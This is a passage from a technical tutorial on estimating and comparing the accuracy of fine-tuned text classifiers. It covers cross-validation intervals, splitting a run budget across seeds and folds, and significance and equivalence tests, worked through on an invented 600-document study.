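| The same correction, described as using a t multiplier | 1.86 with multiplier 2.78 | 75.9% | 75.5% |
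| Fold standard deviation, not divided, multiplier 1.96 | 1.96 | 87.4% | 86.5% |
| Cross-validation on 500 bootstrap samples | varies | 66.9% | 22.4% |

Roth recommends the undivided fold standard deviation because its coverage came closest to 95%. The shortfall is smaller than it looks because the withheld half is noisy, and even a correct 95% interval would have reached only about 88% to 92% coverage in this experiment.

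The two versions of Nadeau and Bengio's correction have identical coverage, more likely because both used a multiplier of 1.96 than because different multipliers happened to cancel, as Roth claims. With the same variance estimate, a larger multiplier always gives a wider interval, and the 76% coverage fits the pattern in the table for a half-width of 1.31. With the t multiplier, the corrected interval would be almost as wide as the one Roth recommends and should cover the true value nearly as often.

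The bootstrap failed badly for decision trees. Duplicate rows are a more likely cause than Roth's explanation, which is that the instability of trees made the intervals too narrow. A bootstrap sample draws rows with replacement, so it contains many rows more than once. With five folds, about 55% of the test rows then have an identical copy in the training set. Trees gained most from such copies in Roth's duplication experiment, so their intervals were probably centred too high.

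Roth tested no neural networks on these tabular datasets. Fine-tuning adds seed variance and occasional failed runs, so the coverage percentages may not carry over to text. The reasons for the poor coverage still apply, because five folds give only five scores, and those scores are correlated whatever the model.

For Model A, the main options give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Standard error | Interval |
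|---|---|---|
| Fold standard deviation divided by √5, multiplier 1.96 | 1.1 points | 81.0 ± 2.2 |
| Single results on 600 documents, multiplier 1.96 | 1.6 points | 81.0 ± 3.1 |
| Nadeau and Bengio's correction, multiplier 2.78 | 1.7 points | 81.0 ± 4.7 |
| Fold standard deviation, not divided, multiplier 1.96 | 2.5 points | 81.0 ± 5.0 |

The corrected interval with the t multiplier is the most sensible choice for a claim about the learning procedure. It needs no extra runs, and it is close to the roughly ±4.8 points that Varoquaux's bounds imply for 600 documents at the 95% level. The same correction is used in tests of the difference between two models, which must also account for the shared documents.

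A reader can also apply the correction to a published table if the paper gives the number of folds and states that the figure after ± is the standard deviation across folds. For one five-fold cross-validation, the half-width of the corrected 95% interval is 1.9 times the printed figure. For ten folds it is 1.04 times that figure, so the printed range happens to be close to a 95% interval.

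## Dividing a fixed number of runs among folds, repetitions and seeds

After five runs, the most sensible 95% interval for Model A's accuracy extends almost five points on either side of 81.0%. Suppose the researcher has time for 25 runs per model. They could keep the five folds and train with five seeds for each. They could randomly split the documents into five folds five times and use a new seed for every run. Or they could divide the documents once into 25 folds of 24. The three designs take about the same computing time, but they reduce different sources of error.

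### What more runs can average out

Let *R* be the number of partitions and *N* the number of runs per model. A simple model of the variance of the mean accuracy has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = D + \frac{P}{R} + \frac{s^2}{N}$$

*D* comes from which 600 documents the researcher happened to label, so adding runs doesn't change it. The formula for correlated scores in the previous section has a floor for the same reason. *P* comes from how a single partition groups those documents. The last part comes from the seeds, and *s* is the standard deviation of one run's score when only its seed changes.

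Suppose *s* is 2 points on a fold of 120 documents, about what one would expect if two runs disagree on 10% of the documents. Models A and B use independent seeds, so their seed variances add. Model A's mean is 2.0 points higher than Model B's. Seed noise alone gives this difference a standard error of √(2 × 4/5) = 1.3 points after five runs of each model, and √(2 × 4/25) = 0.6 points after 25.

The other two parts need assumed values. Let *D* be 1.5 squared points (a standard deviation of 1.2 points) and *P* be 0.25 squared points (a standard deviation of 0.5 points). With these values, the standard error of Model A's mean over five runs is 1.6 points, the same as the binomial formula gives for 600 documents.

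| Design | Runs per model | Predictions per document | Partition part | Seed part | Standard error of Model A's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five folds, one seed each | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.60 points |
| Five folds, five seeds each | 25 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.38 points |
| Five partitions into five folds, new seed for every run | 25 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 1.31 points |
| 25 folds, one seed each | 25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.80 | 1.38 to 1.60 points |

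The last row gives a range because fold size can change *s*. If all runs are equally good and the seed only affects which borderline documents each run gets right, a score has a standard deviation of 4.5 points on 24 documents, compared with 2 on 120. Averaging 25 scores on 24 documents leaves 0.9 points of seed noise, the same as averaging five scores on 120, because both designs label each document only once. If instead the seed makes some whole runs better than others, as when runs fail, fold size hardly matters and 25 runs average out the noise equally well in every design.

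These figures leave out the effect of a sample with unusually instructive documents, which adds to *D* and makes all four designs less precise.

### Telling seeds from folds

If each fold is run once, with its own seed, the researcher can't tell why Model A scored 84.2% on fold 2. The test documents may have been easy, the training documents may have been helpful, or the seed may have been lucky. The variance of Model A's five fold scores is 6.4 squared points. If the standard deviation across seeds were 2 points, seeds would account for about 4 of the 6.4, but the researcher couldn't work that out from the five scores alone.

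Crossing seeds with folds separates the two effects. The researcher trains with the same five seeds on every fold, which gives a grid of 25 scores:

1. In each fold, calculate the variance of the five scores. Only the seed differs between them, so the average of these variances over the folds estimates *s*².
2. Average the five scores in each fold, and calculate the variance of the five averages. It estimates the fold variance plus *s*²/5.
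3. Subtract a fifth of the result of step 1 from the result of step 2. The remainder estimates the variance between folds, without the seeds.
4. Average the scores for each seed over the folds, to see whether one seed does well everywhere.

If this grid gave an estimate of 2 points for *s*, the 95% interval would be about 1.5 to 2.9 points. Using two seeds per fold would take only ten runs, but the interval would widen to 1.2–4.9 points.

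Crossing folds with seeds makes the mean less precise if some seeds are good on every fold, as one set of initial weights seemed to be in the BERT experiments of Dodge and colleagues. The grid contains only five seeds, so it averages that effect over five draws instead of 25. A researcher who mainly wants a precise mean should therefore use a new seed for every run and keep the grid for studies of the seed's effect.

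### How much precision a new split adds

The values of *D* and *P* above are assumptions. Eve and colleagues measured how much precision extra splits add in practice and expressed it as a sample gain. If 20 splits have a sample gain of 7, a single split would need a test set seven times as large to give an equally precise score.

To measure the gain, they needed to know the true accuracy of every fitted model almost exactly, so they simulated small studies inside large public datasets. For text they used Yelp reviews with one to five stars, and reserved 600,000 of them as a reference set. Each simulated study then went as follows:

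1. Draw 1,250 other reviews to play the part of the labelled dataset.
2. Divide them at random into 750 for training, 250 for choosing among the checkpoints of three epochs, and 250 for testing.
3. Fine-tune all weights of the model, and score the chosen checkpoint on the 250 test reviews.
4. Score the same checkpoint on the reference set, and subtract this near-exact accuracy from the test score. The difference is the error that the small test set caused.
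5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20 random splits, and average the errors.

They repeated the study 50 times and calculated the variance of the averaged error. For comparison, they did the same with a single split and larger and larger test sets. These are the sample gains:

| Model | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits | 95% interval for 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 5.2 to 11.1 |
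| XLM-RoBERTa | 3.6 | 8.6 | 11.1 | 7.9 to 16.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 to 9.8 |

Averaged over 20 splits, BERT's score was as precise as that of a single model tested on about 1,850 reviews, although the study contained only 1,250. This is possible because a single model gets some borderline reviews right or wrong by chance, and averaging over 20 models removes most of the resulting variation in the score.

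Going from five splits to 20 lowered the standard deviation of the error by 29% for BERT, 43% for XLM-RoBERTa and 31% for Qwen. Four times as much independent test data would have lowered it by 50%. The intervals are too wide to show which model gains most. When Eve and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 50 repetitions, the estimates tended to be 3% to 14% too high, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

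The sample gain of 7.4 excludes any error that comes from the models being better or worse than usual, because step 4 subtracts each model's true accuracy. The excluded error includes the part that all 20 models share because they learned from the same 1,250 reviews, so the whole standard error does not necessarily shrink by a factor of √7.4. Eve and colleagues state that the covariance between splits is typically ten to a thousand times as large in the raw scores as in the adjusted ones. Extra splits therefore help less than the table suggests for a claim about a learning procedure.

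### New seeds or new splits?

Many researchers spend extra runs on new seeds for one fixed split. To analyse this practice, Eve and colleagues divide the error from a finite test set into a shared part, *A*₁, and a part specific to each fit, *A*₂. The shared part is the error that every model trained on this split would make on average, because the test texts happen to be easier or harder than usual. The specific part depends on which of those texts a particular run gets wrong. With *K* seeds on one split, the variance of the averaged error is

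$$A_1 + \frac{A_2}{K}$$

New seeds reduce only the second term, so the sample gain cannot exceed (*A*₁ + *A*₂)/*A*₁. On one fold of the invented study, the binomial formula gives a total of 12.8 squared points, of which the seed contributes 4, so the gain is limited to 12.8/8.8, or about 1.5. Even a thousand seeds on fold 1 would give an estimate no more precise than testing a single model on about 175 documents.

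Eve and colleagues then compared training 20 times on a single split, using a new seed each time, to training once on each of 20 random splits. They used simulated regression data with 100 training examples and repeated the comparison 1,000 times.

| Learning procedure | Share of the error specific to each fit | Gain from 20 seeds on one split | Gain from 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear, no randomness) | 0% | 1.0 | 3.9 |
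| ExtraTrees with 200 trees | 1% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Small neural network | 55% | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Regression on 50 randomly drawn features | 65% | 2.3 | 9.3 |

In every row, new splits lowered the standard deviation of the error by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 relative to new seeds. Even the two procedures with a large random component gained about three to four times as much from new splits as from new seeds.

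The experiment included no language models, and it does not quite settle the choice in the invented study. Its fixed-split arm tested every model on the same fifth of the data, whereas five folds with five seeds each already test all 600 documents in the invented study, so new partitions can reduce only *P*. In the budget table, that lowers the standard error from 1.38 to 1.31 points, a factor of only 1.05. But a run on a new partition takes no more compute than a run with a new seed on an old one, and it can use a new seed too. Repeating the old folds makes sense only when the researcher wants to measure the seed's effect separately.

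### When one of the models sometimes fails

Extra runs help much more when some runs fail than when there is only ordinary seed noise. If Model A failed in one run out of ten and scored 50% in the failed runs, failures alone would give a single run a standard deviation of 9.3 points. The standard error of the mean would be 4.2 points after five runs and 1.9 after 25. The chance of seeing at least one failure would be 41% with five runs and 93% with 25.

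Eve and colleagues compared BERT and XLM-RoBERTa using 3,000 Yelp reviews. BERT's mean accuracy on the reference set was 0.56 points higher because XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed. The share of repetitions that found this ranking rose only from 24% with one split to 30% with five, but reached 56% with 20. The improvement from one split to 20 is statistically significant (p = 0.0025).

A single split found the correct ranking less often with larger test sets, in at most 18% of repetitions. A larger test set compares one pair of fitted models more precisely, and XLM-RoBERTa was better in most pairs. Including the failures in the average requires more training runs.

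Twenty splits may have come close to the best result possible with this much data. Across repetitions, the difference between the two models' true mean accuracies over 20 runs had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, more than three times the average difference. If these differences were normally distributed, BERT would lead in only about 62% of repetitions, even with every fitted model's accuracy known exactly. Better training might help more than extra splits, because the runs lasted three epochs, or about 210 steps, and Mosbach and colleagues prevented most of BERT's failures with a much longer schedule.

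The number of splits mattered less with 1,000 training reviews, where BERT had a larger lead of 2.9 points. Using more splits raised the share of repetitions that found this ranking only from 68% to 78%, which could be chance. On an image task where fewer runs failed, two networks differed by 3.9 points, and the share of the 50 repetitions that ranked them correctly rose from 78% with one split to 100% with 20.

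### Is one pass through the folds enough?

O'Connell and Speiser seem to reach the opposite conclusion about repetition. They start from the fact that every observation affects a cross-validated mean in two roles, as a test case and as training material for the models that label other cases. The splits determine how much weight it has in each role. From these weights they derive an exact formula for the variance, which they divide into two parts:

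$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean of } R \text{ partitions}) = \text{sampling variance} + \frac{\text{split noise of one partition}}{R}$$

The sampling variance comes from the draw of the dataset and depends only on the sizes of the dataset and the training sets, so it is the same for every way of splitting. The split noise comes from how the observations happen to fall into folds. The budget model has the same structure, with *D* as the sampling variance and *P* as the split noise, but it also has a part for seeds, which the theory holds fixed or averages out.

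Their main result concerns the first-order variance, the part that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* and dominates in large samples. In k-fold cross-validation, every observation is tested once and used for training *k* − 1 times. This equal weighting makes the first-order split noise zero, so no other design with the same training size can have a lower first-order variance. Random splits test some observations more often than others. If the training role is negligible, *S* random splits with 20% test sets have 1 + 4/*S* times the first-order variance of k-fold cross-validation, which is 80% more for five splits and 20% more for 20. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) finds the same ranking for a related family of estimators, with rotation through folds giving the smallest variance in large samples and any finite number of random splits giving a larger one.

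This explains part of what Eve and colleagues observed, because their main experiments used random splits. They argue that researchers should not stop at five splits, because the gains for every procedure were still rising then. For ridge regression with 1,000 training examples, the measured gains were 2.7 after five splits, 4.1 after 20 and 4.8 after 200. The imbalance of random splits alone would produce gains of 2.8, 4.2 and 4.9. For such a stable procedure, the later splits merely made up for documents that the first five had tested too often or not at all, so a single five-fold partition should reach a gain of about 5 with five runs.

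Eve and colleagues' own check points the same way. On medical images, they compared random splits with repeated five-fold cross-validation:

| Network | 5 runs, random splits | 5 runs, five folds | 20 runs, random splits | 20 runs, four partitions into five folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| WideResNet101 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 8.5 |

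Folds did better with five runs on all three networks, and the two methods were about equal with 20, although the intervals are wide. For two of the networks, the gain still rose well above 5 with repeated folds. Uneven testing can't explain that rise, because each partition tests every image exactly once.

The remaining gain comes from the instability of the fitted models. O'Connell and Speiser's result that k-fold has no first-order split noise requires the joint effects of several observations to be small. In fine-tuning, exchanging a few training texts or changing the seed can alter the predictions for many borderline documents. In the budget table, partition and seed noise together make up 1.05 of the 2.55 squared points after five runs. O'Connell and Speiser note that when joint effects are as large as the first-order terms, the split noise is too, and repetition then reduces it. The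 measured gains are therefore compatible with their theorem, and fine-tuned models belong with the unstable procedures.

### Why not use 25 folds?

O'Connell and Speiser also prove that the first-order variance of k-fold cross-validation doesn't depend on *k*, as long as the procedure behaves much the same at the training sizes compared. Each observation's total share of the training is 1/*n* for any number of folds, so the extra overlap between training sets when there are many folds has no first-order effect, although textbooks often warn that it increases the variance.

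They show that, under stronger conditions, a fixed number of runs is best used on a single partition with as many folds as possible, which would favour the 25 folds. One condition is that a larger training set doesn't increase the sampling variance. Another concerns the sign of an interaction between training and test cases. They can calculate this sign for simple models but not for a transformer.

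A test of the theory used a smoother, which predicts each outcome from a weighted average of nearby ones. The predicted variances were within 6% of the measured ones in all 51 combinations of design, metric and sample size. With 250 observations, the variance of the squared error fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out. But the smoother has no seed, and a single observation barely changes its predictions, so we can learn little about fine-tuning from this test.

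When the seed affects results, the 25-fold design has the weakness shown in the budget table. Each document gets only one prediction, so the random variation from that run remains in the score.

Small folds also cause problems for some metrics. With 25 folds, a class of 15 documents would be missing from at least ten. Within-fold AUC is calculated only from pairs of documents in the same fold, so 25 folds use one in 25 of the available pairs. O'Connell and Speiser prove that this adds noise that grows with the number of folds. In their simulations, five folds gave a more precise AUC than ten at every sample size.

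Using 25 folds instead of five increases the training set from 480 documents to 576. This would raise the score by about 1.1 points if the model improved at the same rate as Chang and colleagues' model. As with the choice between five and ten folds, most of this benefit cancels out when models are compared.

### Deciding when to stop

The value of another partition depends on how similar the errors of different runs are. If every run gets the same documents wrong, more runs only confirm what the first ones found. Eve and colleagues turned this idea into a statistic, the redundancy, which a researcher can calculate after three random splits:

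1. For each pair of splits, find the texts that were in both test sets.
2. Calculate the correlation between the two models' results (right or wrong) on these texts.
3. Average the correlations over the pairs, and multiply by the share of texts in each test set.

With ω for the redundancy, the expected sample gain from *K* splits is roughly

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\omega}$$

With 20% test sets, ω is at most 0.2, and at that value the gain levels off at 5. At ω = 0.1, the gain reaches 6.9 after 20 splits and levels off at 10. The formula omits an effect of texts that are tested in one split and used for training in another, which matters most in very small datasets. On the Yelp reviews, the two encoders had redundancies of 0.078 to 0.126, and the formula's predictions were 0.72 to 1.21 times the measured gains.

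High redundancy after three splits is a good reason to stop adding splits, while low redundancy only means that more may be worthwhile. Eve and colleagues tested the statistic in a preregistered analysis of 12,150 simulated studies. In the third of studies with the highest redundancy after three splits, none used a procedure whose gain reached 10 with 20 splits. In the third with the lowest redundancy, only 34% used one whose gain reached even 7.

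Tuning inside each training set can lower the redundancy, because the search may choose different settings each time. In a simulation with 20 splits, a grid search raised the gain for a small neural network from 6.8 to 14.2. It made little difference for ExtraTrees, for which the search nearly always chose the same settings.

The statistic needs texts that two splits have both tested, and the folds of one partition have none in common. A researcher who uses k-fold cross-validation can instead compare two complete partitions. This takes ten runs, but it uses all 600 documents, whereas two random 20% test sets share only about 24. Let *d* be the share of documents on which one partition's model is right and the other's is wrong, and *p* the accuracy. The correlation between their results is

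$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

and *R* partitions multiply the variance from a single partition by about ρ + (1 − ρ)/*R*. If the results for Model A differ on 76 of the 600 documents, ρ is 0.59, the value implied by the budget table. The last column below converts the gain in precision into the number of documents that a single five-fold partition would need.

| Partitions into five folds | Runs per model | Standard error of Model A's mean | Equivalent number of documents |
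|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.60 points | 600 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.42 points | 760 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.31 points | 890 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.27 points | 950 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.22 points | 1,020 |

For most comparisons, the best use of 25 runs per model is therefore five partitions into five folds, with a new recorded seed for every run and the same partitions for both models. This also follows the advice of Bouthillier and colleagues to vary as many sources of randomness as possible. Researchers limited to ten runs per model get more than half of the improvement from the second partition alone.

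At five minutes a run, going from one partition to five takes another 200 minutes for the two models and adds as much precision as labelling about 290 more documents. The next 25 runs per model add only as much as labelling about 60. Beyond that point, the researcher should label more documents if possible, since new documents also make the result depend less on whether the first 600 were good training material.

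## Testing whether one model beats another

Model A leads Model B by 2.0 points. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a lead at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were equally good. The result is called the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For Model A's lead, three common tests give p-values of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.12. The p-values differ because the tests rest on different assumptions about what would change if someone repeated the study.

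### Pair the documents, not the seeds

Both models labelled the same 600 documents, so an easy sample raises both scores and its effect largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose A alone labelled 36 documents correctly and B alone labelled 24, which gives A its lead of 12. Both were right on 450 documents and wrong on the other 90.

To find the standard error of the lead, count a document as +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The mean of these values is the lead Δ, and the mean of their squares is *d*, the share of documents on which exactly one model is right. The variance of the lead is therefore

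$$\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}$$

With *d* = 0.10 and Δ = 0.02, the standard error is 1.3 points. If the researcher had tested each model on a separate sample of 600 documents, it would have been 2.3 points, and matching the paired design would have taken over 1,900 documents per model. A researcher who only checks whether the ± ranges in a table overlap loses the precision gained from pairing.

Folds can be paired in the same way, as long as both models use the same saved partition. Model A's leads on the five folds are 0, 3.3, 1.7, 3.3 and 1.7 points.

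Some researchers also pair runs by seed. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, checked whether this helps. They trained an encoder with 400 million weights to recognise unsafe prompts, using each of 15 seeds once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. Runs with the same seed started from the same classification layer and received the texts in the same order. If some seeds were good for both methods, the paired scores would correlate positively, but the correlation was −0.36. Full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points, and pairing by seed widened the 90% interval for that lead from 1.17–2.95 to 1.08–3.04.

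The negative correlation is probably chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.19. But a useful positive correlation is unlikely in general, because small differences early in training grow until two runs have little in common. Two different pretrained models have even less in common, because their layers may differ in size, which would put the same random numbers in different places. Researchers should therefore treat the seeds of two models as separate draws. If there are several runs per fold, they can average each model's scores within the fold before subtracting one model's average from the other's.

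### Three tests on the same ten runs

The paired t-test divides the mean difference across the five folds by its estimated standard error. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.39 points, so the standard error is 1.39/√5 = 0.62 and *t* is 2.0/0.62 = 3.21. With four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of folds), p is 0.03.

This calculation treats the five differences as independent, as if each fold came from a new dataset. The corrected resampled t-test instead uses Nadeau and Bengio's corrected standard error, which for five folds is 1.5 times as large, or 0.94 points. This lowers *t* to 2.14 and raises p to 0.10.

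McNemar's test ignores the folds and uses only the 60 documents on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the models were equally accurate, A would have an even chance of being the one that is right on each of these documents. The number A gets right would then have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of √60/2 = 3.9. The observed 36 is 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a p-value of 0.12. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.16.

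| Test | Standard error | p | 95% interval for the lead | What it treats as random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.62 points | 0.03 | 0.3 to 3.7 | Fold differences, assumed independent |
| Corrected resampled t-test | 0.94 points | 0.10 | −0.6 to 4.6 | Fold differences, with an assumed correlation of 0.2 |
| McNemar's test | 1.29 points | 0.12 | −0.5 to 4.5 | Test documents, with the fitted models held fixed |

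Both t-tests probably make A's lead look more certain than it is. With about 12 disagreements per fold, the fold differences should have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, and one of 1.4 or less would occur by chance only about 8% of the time. McNemar's test doesn't use the spread across folds, so an unusually small spread doesn't affect it.

McNemar's test has a different weakness, in that a single failed run can produce a significant result. Suppose again that Model A's run on fold 3 fails and labels only 60 of the 120 documents correctly. If A's errors are unrelated to B's, A alone would be right on about 43 documents overall and B alone on 64. B's lead would then be significant under McNemar's test (p = 0.04), but the corrected t-test would give a p of 0.70 because the lead comes almost entirely from one fold. Dietterich recommended McNemar's test when researchers can train each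 model only once. The test suits claims about particular fitted models better than claims about learning procedures.

McNemar's test also applies only to accuracy. For macro F1, the researcher can swap the two models' predictions on a random half of the documents, recalculate the difference in pooled macro F1, and repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of these repetitions that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. This takes no extra training. If several documents share an author, the researcher should swap the predictions for all of that author's documents together.

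The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the fold differences, can't give a significant result with five folds. Even if one model wins every fold, the two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.06. In the invented study, fold 1 is a tie and A wins the other four, so p is 2/16 = 0.125.

### Repeating the folds can make chance look significant

Suppose the researcher repeats the five-fold cross-validation ten times, and the 50 differences have a mean of 2.0 points and a standard deviation of 2.9. The paired t-test gives a *t* of 4.9 and a p of about 0.00001, while the corrected test gives a *t* of 1.3 and a p of 0.19. With a hundred repetitions, the paired test's *t* would rise to 15, but the corrected test's would hardly change. The paired test treats the differences as independent, although they all come from the same 600 documents.

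Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined how common this mistake is. They searched for studies published between June 2020 and June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15, and found 1,875 that compared predictive models. Only 867 of these clearly reported a test or a confidence interval for the comparison. In 210 studies, the description was clear enough to show how a test had used the fold scores. Of these, 204 (97%) treated the scores as independent, mostly with paired t-tests or Wilcoxon tests. Four of the other six used the corrected t-test. The share making this mistake varied little by year, journal policy or whether the researchers had published their code.

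To measure the damage, Zeng and colleagues ran simulations in which any significant difference had to be a false positive:

1. Draw a small dataset from a large public one.
2. Make two copies, and shuffle the labels of the same share of samples in each, choosing the samples independently.
3. Cross-validate the same algorithm on both copies, using the same folds and scoring against the original labels.
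4. Test the difference between the two sets of scores.

Both copies have the same expected performance, so a valid test should find a significant difference at most 5% of the time. Across 420 combinations of dataset, sample size, noise level and tuning method, the paired t-test found one 19% of the time with a single ten-fold cross-validation. The rate was 77% with 30 repetitions and kept rising towards 100% with more.

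In the one dataset where Zeng and colleagues could compare the two directly, a t-test on individual results had a false positive rate of 38%, against 24% for a t-test on fold averages, both with one ten-fold cross-validation. McNemar's test on pooled predictions also uses individual results, so its p-value of 0.12 may be somewhat too low as well.

The exact false positive rates may not carry over to fine-tuning, because the simulations used linear models and randomised trees, not neural networks. The shuffled labels also stayed in place for all folds, so one copy could have luckier errors than the other in every fold. This may make the folds more strongly correlated than in a comparison of two models trained on the same labels. The corrected t-test's false positive rate did depend on the simulation design. In the main simulations it was clearly above 5% in 19% of the combinations with five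 folds and 44% of those with ten, but it stayed under control in an alternative set. The rise in false positives with repetition is more general, because any test that treats repeated splits as independent will eventually detect a chance difference between two models on one particular dataset.

### Tests that need their own splits

Dietterich's 5×2 test reduces the dependence by dividing the data into halves. The researcher trains both models on one half and tests them on the other, swaps the halves, and does this for five random divisions. With *D*_A*r* and *D*_B*r* for the two differences in division *r*,

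$$t = \frac{D_{A1}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5} S_r^2}}, \qquad S_r^2 = \frac{(D_{Ar} - D_{Br})^2}{2}$$

The statistic has roughly a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The two training sets in each division have no texts in common, which makes *S*_r² a better estimate of the variance. But the numerator uses only one of the ten differences. In the invented study, that difference would come from 300 test documents and have a standard error of 1.8 points. If A were truly 2 points better, the test would detect it only about 15% of the time.

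Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP, for "split-half repeated". It divides the dataset into random halves and cross-validates both models separately within each half. Averaging over the folds gives one difference per half, and the researcher repeats this with new halves. Since the two halves of one division share no texts, their differences are independent, and the typical gap between them shows how much a difference varies (σ²). Halves from separate divisions do overlap, so the gaps between their differences tend to be smaller, which reveals the correlation ρ. After *J* divisions, the variance of the overall mean is

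$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{2J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

The corrected t-test has to assume a value for the correlation, whereas SHARP estimates it. SHARP kept false positives at about 5% in nearly all the simulations. It detected real differences 27.8 percentage points more often than the 5×2 test, and as often as, or slightly more often than, the corrected t-test.

SHARP has two serious drawbacks for fine-tuning. With 60 divisions and five folds, one of the two settings tested, it takes 600 runs per model. At five minutes a run, the invented study would need 100 hours for its two models. Each run would also train on only 240 documents instead of 480, and the ranking may differ at that size. Zeng and colleagues consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative when data are scarce, and it is the more practical choice for most fine-tuning studies.

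### The right order without proof

A comparison can easily pick the better model without reaching significance. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of documents, as in the invented study, and the researcher uses McNemar's test. The table shows what would happen for several true leads. The last column gives the number of documents needed for an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power).

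| True lead | A scores higher on 600 documents | Significant result on 600 documents | Documents for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 78% | 12% | 7,850 |
| 2 points | 94% | 34% | 1,960 |
| 3 points | 99% | 64% | 870 |
| 4 points | over 99% | 87% | 490 |

If A's true lead were 2 points, it would almost always score higher, but two studies in three would not show a significant difference. The corrected t-test on five folds would detect this lead about 22% of the time if the folds were correlated as the test assumes, and about 8% if they were uncorrelated. A p-value of 0.10 or 0.12 is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally good. If the models cost the same and someone must choose now, A is still the better choice.

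Low power also makes significant results misleading. On 600 documents, a lead has to reach about 2.5 points to be significant. If model A's true lead is 1 point, every significant result in its favour overstates that lead by a factor of about 2.5 or more.

The researcher can increase power by labelling more documents or by training each model more times. To decide which would help more, they can check whether two runs of A disagree about as often as A and B do. If rerunning A with new seeds changes whether it is right on about 10% of documents, all 60 disagreements between A and B may be borderline cases that a new run could reverse. Running each model 25 times instead of five could then cut the standard error of the lead from 1.3 to about 0.6 points. If two runs of A disagree on only 2% of documents, extra runs will help much less, and the researcher needs more labelled documents.

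After repeated cross-validation, the researcher should average each document's results for each model before testing. Repeating cross-validation five times on 600 documents produces 3,000 predictions per model, but there are still only 600 independent documents. A paired t-test on the 600 differences between the models' averages uses the correct sample size, although it still doesn't account for the effect of training on this particular sample.

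Extra runs also make the conclusion easier to reproduce. As Eve and colleagues note, Bouckaert and Frank (2004) studied how the number of repetitions affects the replicability of significance tests. A test is replicable if another researcher with the same data but a new random partition would reach the same conclusion. Suppose A is truly 2 points better and all of the 1.3-point standard error comes from seeds and partitions. Each researcher would then find a significant difference 34% of the time, and two researchers would agree 55% of the time. With five partitions each, they would agree about 88% of the time.

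### Differences too small to matter

A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter, or large but not significant. Researchers can address this by choosing a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences they would treat as no difference.

The Bayesian correlated t-test combines such a region with the corrected standard error. With no prior expectations about the size of the lead, the test gives the true lead a t distribution centred on 2.0 points, with a scale of 0.94 points and four degrees of freedom. If the region is ±1 point, the probability is 83% that A is better by more than a point, 16% that the models are practically equivalent, and under 2% that B is better by more than a point.

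These probabilities are easier to use than a p-value, but they contain no new evidence. The 95% probability that A is better at all is one minus half the corrected test's p-value. They can also change considerably with the researcher's prior expectations. With McNemar's standard error of 1.3 points and no prior expectations, the probability that A is better by more than a point is 78%. It falls to 38% if the researcher expects about two thirds of such differences to be within a point of zero.

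An equivalence test applies the same idea without a prior. Two models count as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely within a margin chosen in advance. Alderete and colleagues chose ±2 points before any run. Their interval for full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA, 1.17 to 2.95, straddled the upper limit, so the test was inconclusive. The margin has to be chosen first because the same interval would have meant "not equivalent" with a margin of ±1 and "equivalent" with ±3.

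They then chose each method's learning rate with the same search on validation data and retrained both with 15 seeds. LoRA now led by 0.37 points, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.75, and the methods were equivalent at all three margins. Unequal tuning had produced most of the original gap, and no test on the original scores could have revealed that. Their intervals reflect only variation between seeds, because every run used the same 1,709 test prompts.

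In the invented study, the 90% interval from the corrected t-test runs from 0.0 to 4.0 points. With a margin of ±2 points, the researcher can't show that the models are equivalent either.

### When two models are nearly the same

Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) prove in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that a confidence interval for the difference between two models can fail even when the intervals for both models are valid. Comparing similar models may cancel most of the noise, but that does not guarantee a valid interval for the difference.

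They use the same kind of stability condition as the earlier work on cross-validation intervals, but apply it to the difference between two models' errors on a text. Let γ measure how much this difference changes when one training example is replaced, and let σ² measure how much the average difference varies from text to text. The comparison is relatively stable if

$$r = \frac{n\,\gamma}{\sigma^2}$$

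shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. For a single model, σ² usually stays roughly constant. For two models that are becoming more alike, σ² shrinks too, so γ has to shrink even faster.

Their example is the lasso, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. They compare two lassos with slightly different penalties, on data where at least one true coefficient is zero. As *n* grows, σ² falls in proportion to 1/*n*², but γ falls no faster than 1/*n*^2.5. The ratio *r* therefore grows at least as fast as √*n*, so collecting more data doesn't help. In simulations with up to 100,000 observations, the usual intervals for the difference were too narrow, although the intervals for each lasso were accurate.

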